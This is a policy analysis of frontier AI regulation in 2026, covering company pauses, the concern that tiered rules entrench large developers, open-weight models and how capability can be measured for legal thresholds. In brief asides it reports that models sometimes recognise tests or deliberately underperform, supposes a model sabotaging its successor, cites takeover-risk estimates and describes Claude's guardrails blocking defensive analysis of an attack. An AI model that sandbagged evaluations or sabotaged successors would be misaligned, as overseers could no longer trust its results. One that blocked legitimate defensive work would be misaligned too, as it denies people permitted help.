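Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, then left the industry in September 2026. Digital Journal's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build models that can improve themselves. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race. He said they tried to do their own work as safely as they could, even if they thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control.

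By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit as well and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism matters because outsiders rely heavily on the documents his team produced, but it does not show that any particular report was wrong.

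Two resignations are also weak evidence of what thousands of other employees think. Unhappy employees are more likely to leave and to speak to journalists, while those who stay may be reluctant to criticize because of their salaries and shares. The July statement, signed by 1,171 employees, is better evidence of how common the worry is. Most signatories presumably still work at frontier companies. They describe much the same pressure as Coxon does, but disagree with him about whether resisting it from inside is better.

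### When companies did slow down

Competition does not always prevent frontier developers from accepting delays voluntarily. OpenAI did so twice in the late summer of 2026, and Anthropic announced a delay in November.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Better security and alignment after the Hugging Face incident | Some work resumed under new controls; the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August |
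| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Frontier training resumed without live internet access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment | Pretraining due to begin in January 2027 |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and it produces much of the skill of recent models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of this training, eleven days after saying that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI says the work during the pause involved significant cost and delayed its frontier research. The pause came close to testing the company's promise to halt at the Critical level, and it counts against the view that such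 promises are only for show.

Even so, OpenAI decided what to stop, for how long, and when it was safe to continue. In September it said that it would resume only once it had additional safeguards and improvements in alignment, and it resumed after eleven days. That may have been long enough, but no outside body had the authority to confirm it or to require a longer pause. Jasper Jackson (2026) objected to another decision that month on the same grounds, arguing in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

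Anthropic's delay is the hardest for the critics to explain, because Amodei says no incident prompted it and the company's weakened policy probably did not require it. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, the first very public, so stopping may have helped protect OpenAI's reputation and network. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and promised as an experiment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

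The six-week delay may still have had little effect on the race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. But the estimate does not measure improvements in security and alignment, which were Amodei's stated aim. Six weeks of work on those could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same day.

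These pauses show that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay of weeks. They don't show what a company would do if safety required a year's delay, or if a rival were about to overtake it. A company's written policy isn't a good guide either. Early in 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, then delayed its next model anyway. Outsiders relying on the weaker policy would have underestimated the company's caution in November, while the earlier version would have led them to think its commitment was firmer than it was.

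### The companies' reply

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely accepted their critics' conclusion that self-regulation is not enough, and both now ask for binding rules. In its response to Florida's motion, OpenAI said that the safe development of AI "starts with" what companies do themselves, which leaves room for others to do more.

Critics can reasonably answer that a company gives up nothing by asking for a law until Congress passes one. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It also found that the companies' statements supporting an option to pause frontier development were all conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreeing to stop at the same time and on terms that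 others could verify. None of the companies said what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

Yet the conditions need not be a sign of bad faith. A company that loses by slowing down alone has good reason to keep racing until a rule slows everyone. Critics who make the structural argument expect this behaviour, so they can't also cite it as proof that the companies are insincere. A fairer test is whether companies support specific bills that would burden them. OpenAI has backed compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act and several state bills, but it still opposes a government veto over releases.

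The largest developers might also welcome some rules for reasons that have little to do with safety, because they can afford audits, security teams and lawyers more easily than their smaller competitors.

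## The case that tiered rules protect large companies

A large developer could support regulation for sincere reasons and still end up with fewer competitors, if smaller ones find the rules harder to meet. Other critics object to the focus on models. Some would rather strengthen the institutions that have to cope with AI, and others think regulation does more harm than the models do.

### How fixed costs favour large developers

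Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A developer needs roughly the same number of lawyers to write a safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose complying with the full set of duties costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, 2% for one with $500 million, and 25% for a startup with $40 million.

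The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made this argument for years on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". Its *AI Model Facts* points out that a startup may have no compliance team or even a general counsel, and that several states might each require it to disclose different things. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it invests in such companies, but its reasoning is sound.

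The size of the costs is much less clear. a16z itself complains that judges weighing the costs and benefits of state AI laws almost never have the data. At the frontier, computing power is a far bigger barrier than compliance. If a training run costs $300 million, another $10 million for compliance adds about 3%, which would rarely decide whether a newcomer enters the market.

Compliance could become a larger expense relative to training as computing gets cheaper. If the same run cost $30 million in a few years and the law had not changed, compliance would add a third to that cost. This is why staff at a16z call any computing figure in a law "just a time bomb".

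Large companies also have better access to officials. A developer with a policy office in Washington can explain early why a proposed test is impractical, while a startup may not hear of the test until it is final. Over time, the rules may fit the way large companies already work. In the worst case, the regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture.

### Whether a revenue exemption solves the problem

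Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies, but "small" is hard to define. Writing for a16z in May 2025, Appenzeller and Perault argued in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that neither computing power nor training cost separates startups from large companies. They wrote that several developers often contribute to one model, and estimated that as much as 90% of the true cost comes before the final training run.

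Their example is a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's open Llama model on reasoning examples from one of DeepSeek's own models. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000. The research behind the examples very likely cost millions, and including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research would bring the total closer to $1 billion. A regulator could therefore put the same model far below or far above a $100 million threshold, depending on which costs it counted.

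Revenue is easier to measure and is a better indicator of whether a company can afford lawyers. Appenzeller and Perault wanted a high threshold, and said a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas would still separate startups from large companies. They thought a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado would cover many startups. California's $500 million threshold, which New York and Illinois copied, is a hundred times the Colorado figure.

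Amodei has cited these exemptions as proof that the laws spare small companies. Frazier (2026) replies in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute this, and that lawmakers should look at what companies actually experience. Startups are concerned partly because revenue may not remain the only test. Both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act also count spending on AI. Appenzeller and Perault argue that spending heavily on training should not make a company "Big Tech," since a challenger has to do so to catch up.

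Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *More on SB 53*, a commentary he wrote before California's law passed, that a threshold can also penalize growth. If the duties cost $10 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns, it needs another $50 million in revenue to cover that cost, so some companies might prefer to stay below the threshold. This matters less for AI developers than for most businesses, because a company that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks.

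The threshold also counts revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Chilson cites a figure of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. A bank that trained its own frontier model would have all the duties from the start, which gives it one more reason to buy from an existing developer. Chilson accepts that nearly all such companies would buy anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive.

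He also thought the bill placed no duties on startups that adapt other companies' models. A reader of his post disagreed, pointing out that the bill counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. On that reading, a startup that made minor changes to a very large open model might itself become a frontier developer, with the lighter duties that apply below the revenue threshold.

The exemption is hardest to defend on safety grounds. A developer's low revenue does not make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP any safer, and the California legislature said in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might need further legislation. Chilson therefore advises companies not to rely on the exemption lasting. A revenue threshold cannot both protect small developers and cover every dangerous model. For now, the exemption removes most of the direct cost for small companies, which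 answers much of the entrenchment argument, but they still have less access to officials.

### The testing criteria that only large companies saw

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration gave critics a clear example of unequal access. On 4 August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the framework but the administration did not plan to publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

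Seeing the criteria, even if they are voluntary, lets a company fix likely failures before it submits a model and plan its launch around the review. Without seeing them, a company cannot tell whether the government would want to review its model at all. Customers might also come to prefer government-reviewed models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* called the arrangement favouritism.

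On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the Center for American Progress, on the centre-left. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they warned that sharing the criteria only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security.

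Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the documents. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the request. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

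It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and the details of a test for cyberattacks might help attackers. But these reasons only justify withholding the questions. The government could say which models it wants to review, and on what grounds, without revealing the questions.

The episode is better evidence of unequal access than of actual harm. The framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so few small companies would submit anything today. The harm would be greater if Congress wrote the same criteria into law or if federal agencies bought only reviewed models. Publishing the criteria would solve most of the problem without giving up tiers. The state laws are tiered, and anyone can read their thresholds.

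### Models that anyone can download

The federal framework also leaves out most models that compete with closed ones on price. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that officials planned to exempt lower-cost open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The exemption might help open developers by sparing them a review, but some told Nolan's newsletter that it could steer customers towards "government-approved" closed models.

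Tiered rules are much harder to apply to open models because developers cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. If an open model turned out to give novices real help with a pathogen, its developer could not improve the filters on those copies, watch for suspicious users or switch the model off. Strict duties for open models therefore have to apply before release, and a realistic test has to include attempts to remove the safeguards.

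If a tier's threshold rises with the frontier, a dangerous capability will fall below it once the best models have advanced, perhaps just as an open-weight model reaches that capability. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, came close to American frontier performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A fixed capability threshold would cover the open model, but American law might be hard to enforce against a developer in China.

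The arrival of Kimi K3 led to talk in Washington of banning Chinese open models, and much of the technology industry objected. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and many startups were among those who signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because it creates single points of failure and leaves outsiders unable to detect problems.

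Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face first used Anthropic's Claude models, but their guardrails blocked much of the work because analysing an attack looked like carrying one out. The company made progress only after switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is good evidence that strict filters can obstruct defenders, though a developer could also fix that by giving vetted defenders a less restricted closed model, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

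Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect companies like his own but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He also disputed the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is again biology, where a defence against a weaponized virus would take years to build even in the best case.

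Both sides have a point, since the balance between attackers and defenders differs by risk. Defenders gain a lot from capable models in software, where a company can send out a fix in days, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. A single rule for every open model would therefore be too strict for some dangers and too weak for others.

### Resilience and institutions before models

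Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start from the idea that if capable models will spread regardless of the rules, society needs ways to withstand them. Their essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on the models.

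They criticise many AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will overcome these limits. They find the same assumption even among some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities as the main way to stay safe. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit the technology around them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They therefore ask what keeps trials slow, whether computer simulations could replace parts of them, and how drug regulators would have to change. They want similar reforms in other institutions. For safety, they favour many layers of defence, with model alignment as only one of them, and they call resilience the most neglected layer.

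Proportionate oversight matters less in this view, because a tier only controls what developers do with a model. Resilience also protects against models that no law covers, including open ones. A hospital with well-secured computers is safer whether an attacker uses Kimi K3, a stolen American model, or no AI at all. A commentary in Just Security raises similar doubts about American technology policy, which for most of a decade has tried to preserve the country's lead by controlling access to key technologies.

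However, if organisations adapt slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, they will also be slow to adopt defences. An attacker needs only one hospital, out of thousands, that has not updated its systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their view is compatible with tiered rules that delay the most dangerous capabilities while defences improve. Their objection is strongest against policies that treat the delay itself as success.

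### Regulation as the main threat

David Sacks worries instead about innovation. In May 2026, while the White House was preparing the executive order that led to the testing framework, he wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, citing Politico and other media, reported that he had phoned Trump to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. White House staff had thought he supported it. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies had asked for 14, and the order Trump signed in June allowed up to 30.

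The case for Sacks's view is that people notice a harmful product more easily than the absence of one that nobody built. Delay could also do serious harm if the American lead is short. If the lead were four months, a compulsory 90-day wait before every release would cut it to about one month in the models customers can use. Foreign models could gain users during the wait, even if American developers had better unreleased models.

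But a review before release doesn't have to stop a company from training its next model, so it reduces the research lead much less. The 30-day review is also voluntary. Sacks objects to "unnecessary" regulation, which leaves open which rules for the most capable models are necessary. His argument is stronger against long waits and conflicting state rules than against a duty to publish test results.

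### How the large developers reply

OpenAI and Anthropic both answer the charge of entrenchment by noting that their proposals cover few companies. This is a fair reply to the argument about fixed costs, since a company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt most of them. Lehane adds that public rules should reduce the concentration of power. Neither reply does much to address the objection about unequal access, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both present when the White House discussed the unpublished criteria.

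Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response, so rules for the frontier would rarely affect them. But in the same post he expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier. When one reaches that level, capability-based rules will have to cover it or exempt the kind of model that is hardest to withdraw.

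Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and none for less capable ones from startups and universities. The same test could be harder on open models. If a closed model failed, its developer could often improve the filters and then sell it. An open model might never pass, because users could remove any filters the developer added. At the top tier, the test could therefore work as a ban on some open releases. That may be justified if the danger is a pandemic, and Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer. But small developers have good reason to see the rule as favouring closed companies.

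The two sides also differ over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Appenzeller and Perault call it the most common way to train a small language model, and the letter's signatories warn against sweeping restrictions on it. Amodei wants to stop only "industrial-scale" operations, especially Chinese ones, and agrees that the remedies should be targeted. Restrictions that reached beyond those operations could take away one of the cheapest ways for a startup to compete.

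Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they would endanger China too. Without such an agreement, compulsory tests could keep an American open model off the market while a Chinese one with the same abilities remained free to download.

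## Can capability be measured well enough to set the tiers?

Amodei proposes that only sufficiently capable models should have to pass a safety test, so someone has to decide which models those are. Regulators could draw the line by training computation, scores on general benchmarks, tests for specific dangers, or an estimate of the risk itself. In general, the closer a measure comes to the actual harm, the harder it is for outsiders to check.

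| Where to draw the line | What it measures | Who can verify it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train the model | The developer, or an auditor with its records | Developers learn to get the same ability from less computation |
| Benchmark scores | General ability compared with other models | Anyone, for public models; only people with access, for internal ones | One number hides strengths and weaknesses, and may not match real work |
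| Danger tests | Ability to help with a particular harm | Developers, government institutes and specialist evaluators | Tasks run out, results depend on effort, and simulations stand in for real attacks |
| Estimated risk | Chance of harm, given safeguards and use | Assessors with deep access, and only partly | It rests on judgement that nobody can check against past cases |

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares what a government could limit to slow AI development, and the same trade-off applies. One option is to control how companies divide their computing power, for example by requiring at least 70% to go to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research. An auditor inside the company could check those shares without judging how capable any model is. But the shares don't show what the company achieves with the other 5%, so the group would also track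 capability and adjust the shares.

Another option avoids measuring capability. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some minimum time earlier, such as nine months. A date is easy to check, although auditors would still have to decide which uses counted as AI research. The group thinks a cap on estimated risk would be the best option if regulators could run it well, but also the hardest to run.

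### Training compute

An auditor with a developer's records can check how much computation a training run used, even without knowing what the model is good at. Outsiders are much less able to check this, because developers usually keep the number secret.

Compute thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. By January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, a developer could reproduce today's 10^26-level ability with about a seventh of the computation and stay well under the state's threshold.

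The rate is uncertain, and small developers may benefit less than the average suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would take about 25 months, a short time for a legislature.

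On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some that advanced the frontier, so some frontier models were already below the state thresholds. Public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same that day and added that some models used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

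*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California's law counts that too, so the two numbers are directly comparable. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. A reply to backslashN notes that Mythos and Fable may well exceed that threshold. But the law would not treat most of Anthropic's 2026 models as frontier models, so Anthropic would have no legal duty to publish a risk summary when it released them. A rival that trained as efficiently and never crossed 10^26 would have none of the law's frontier duties. The same problem would arise in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect.

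Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks the company trains more efficiently, though he admits he doesn't know their figures. At sixfold annual gains, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 15 months of progress, after which lawmakers would need to lower it again.

Lower computing needs also make a threshold harder to enforce abroad. backslashN worries about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, so a three-month run of 10^26 calculations needs about 32,000 chips. A run of 10^25 calculations over the same period needs about 3,200, which would be much easier to hide.

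### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that accounts for efficiency. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.7, or about 2, which means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

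In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses and argued for using the measure in shared safety standards. He suggested limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

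Loss is a better measure than compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, even if the amount of computation stays the same. But companies can't yet compare their losses. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, and Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens. Suppose a word carries 1.4 units of surprise. A company that treats the word as one token records a loss of 1.4, while one that splits it into two tokens records an average of 0.7. Both models predict the word equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a dataset for every company to use.

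Kaplan's objection is more serious, because a shared dataset would not fix it. Loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
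|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push companies to pretrain smaller models and then do more, possibly less safe, training afterwards.

Companies could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one measure among several. That seems right, since loss gives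 early warning of a stronger base model but reveals little about the finished product.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Single benchmarks make poor thresholds because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with this by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method as item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who took different exams.

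In the index's basic form, the expected score on a benchmark is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model 20 points above it scores 88%, and a model 50 points above it scores 99.3%. Another ten points of capability would add less than half a percentage point, so that benchmark would no longer separate strong models. Harder benchmarks would still separate them, and the index can link old and new benchmarks through models tested on both.

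Anyone who can use a public model can test it this way, while testing internal models requires the company's cooperation. But the score is only relative. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, but that number doesn't show whether the model could help make a pathogen. A regulator would have to find out which dangers appear at which score, and the answer could differ between models.

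A model with a higher overall score can also be weaker at a particular skill. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A threshold of 165 on the overall score would have put Astra in a higher tier than Fable, which scored 164 overall, even though Fable did better on software engineering, the skill that matters more if the worry is cyberattacks or automated AI research.

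Scores can also change after a model's release. By November, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 169, presumably because it had added new results. A three-point change equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year. That hardly matters to a researcher, but it could decide whether a law covers a model.

The index can also fail to predict how well models do real work. Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own office and graded the results by hand, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, so an ECI threshold would have put them in the same tier, but Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks and Fable scored 17 points higher.

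Part of the explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, required models to gather context and use tools. The 17-point gap on these tasks shows that the index can miss a large difference in useful ability, some of which a company would need to automate its research. It doesn't show that Fable is more dangerous, because the tasks come from one small organisation and don't measure danger.

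Measuring the speed of progress is harder still. Anthropic estimated how much its models' progress on its own version of the index sped up around the time of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it began one model later, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, more than four times as fast. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the company would have been below it with the first starting point and far above it with the second.

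### Tests for specific dangers

Danger tests measure something closer to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind in which novices attempt the core steps of a simulated biological attack with and without a model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Government institutes can run such tests with classified knowledge that companies lack. The public mostly has to trust the results, because publishing the details could help an attacker.

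Chance can strongly affect the results of small trials. Suppose 20 novices work with a model and 20 without, and six succeed with it compared with three without. The model appears to double the success rate, from 15% to 30%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +40 percentage points, so the model might be no help or might help a great deal. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 7 to 23 points. Recruiting and supervising 400 people before every release would be slow and expensive.

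Testers also run out of hard tasks, as METR's time horizons show. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then tests which ones a model can complete. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against how long the tasks take people, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

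That calculation needs tasks the model usually fails. If the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a new model completes most of them, testers can tell that its horizon is beyond 16 hours but can hardly tell whether it is 20 hours or 200. A 200-hour task takes an expert five working weeks, and testers need many such tasks. If horizons doubled every three months, making the tasks four times as long would keep the test useful for only another six months. METR itself now describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

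Time horizons also measure several abilities at once. The LessWrong forum post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's longer tasks also tend to demand more specialist knowledge and problem-solving than its short ones. A model that can work for days without losing track might still fail a long task because it lacks that knowledge. Time horizons are still useful for following trends, but they are a rough basis for a legal threshold.

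When no adequate tests remain, companies rely more on opinion. Anthropic informally polled its staff on how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity, and the 130 responses pointed to a roughly fourfold gain. The company warned against treating quick answers like these as reliable. Even a precise answer would not have shown how much the model sped up progress, because researchers disagree about how productivity affects it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. Anthropic thought a doubling would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain.

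Results also depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different setup, according to EconoTimes (2026). Under a rule with a threshold of 80%, the model's tier would have depended on which setup the testers used. A test of cyberattacks can likewise understate a model's capability, because a criminal group might spend months building better tools than an evaluator could build in a week.

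Finally, testers can't stage a real attack, so they use stand-ins. A novice who completes a simulated procedure might still fail in a real laboratory, where cultures die and equipment breaks. But tests can also understate the danger, because volunteers with a few hours to spare are less persistent than someone who intends to kill people. Models can sometimes recognise a test or deliberately do badly on it.

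Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". The problems above mostly make low scores unreliable, so tests for dangerous capabilities are better evidence for moving a model into a strict tier than for keeping it out. If a model guides novices through a dangerous procedure, testers have learned something important despite the test's limits, but if it fails, they know only that it failed those tasks with the tools and time it was given.

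### Estimating the risk itself

Even a perfect capability test would leave out filters, security and the number of people using a model, all of which a rule based on risk would include. In the AI Futures Project's version of such a rule, several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe in a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates.

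In an example with deliberately rough numbers, the group supposes that moving at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that, with regulation, the United States could cut that risk to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. For three leading companies, the group calculates that this averages roughly 1% per company per month, which it admits is an enormously high limit.

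This approach would reward a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model sabotaging its successor could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing that model. It would get no credit for doing so under a compute limit.

Nobody can check the estimates against experience until it is too late. If a company's true risk of catastrophe were 1% a month, it would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and at 3% a month the chance would still be 69%, so a year without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator tell which assessor was right.

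Assessors need judgement even when they have good access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators with unusually deep access found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Companies would also press assessors for lower capability estimates, and officials could press for higher ones for a firm they disliked. The AI Futures Project accepts both dangers. A compute limit applies to everyone in the same way, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

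### Setting tiers with imperfect measures

Supporters of tiers can reply that the law often uses rough measures. A speed limit doesn't reflect each driver's skill, yet it prevents many deaths. Regulators could allow for error by setting the line well below the level they fear. For a compute threshold, the right margin depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and officials can change the line once a year, they should start at a sixth of the level that worries them today. If a legislature needs two years to change it, the line should start at a thirty-sixth of that level.

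A margin this wide would cover many harmless models. The burden might be acceptable if a separate revenue or spending test exempted small companies, and if crossing the compute threshold triggered only testing and disclosure. Stricter duties could then depend on the test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly accepts compute only as a first filter.

Using several measures together also helps, because they have different weaknesses. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent and either test can trigger the stricter tier, they miss only 4% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 19% of safe ones. In practice the errors would overlap, because a model that underperforms on one test may also underperform on the other, so the miss rate would be between 4% and 20%. Tests of the same kind are more likely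 to share errors, so combining them helps less than combining different kinds of evidence.

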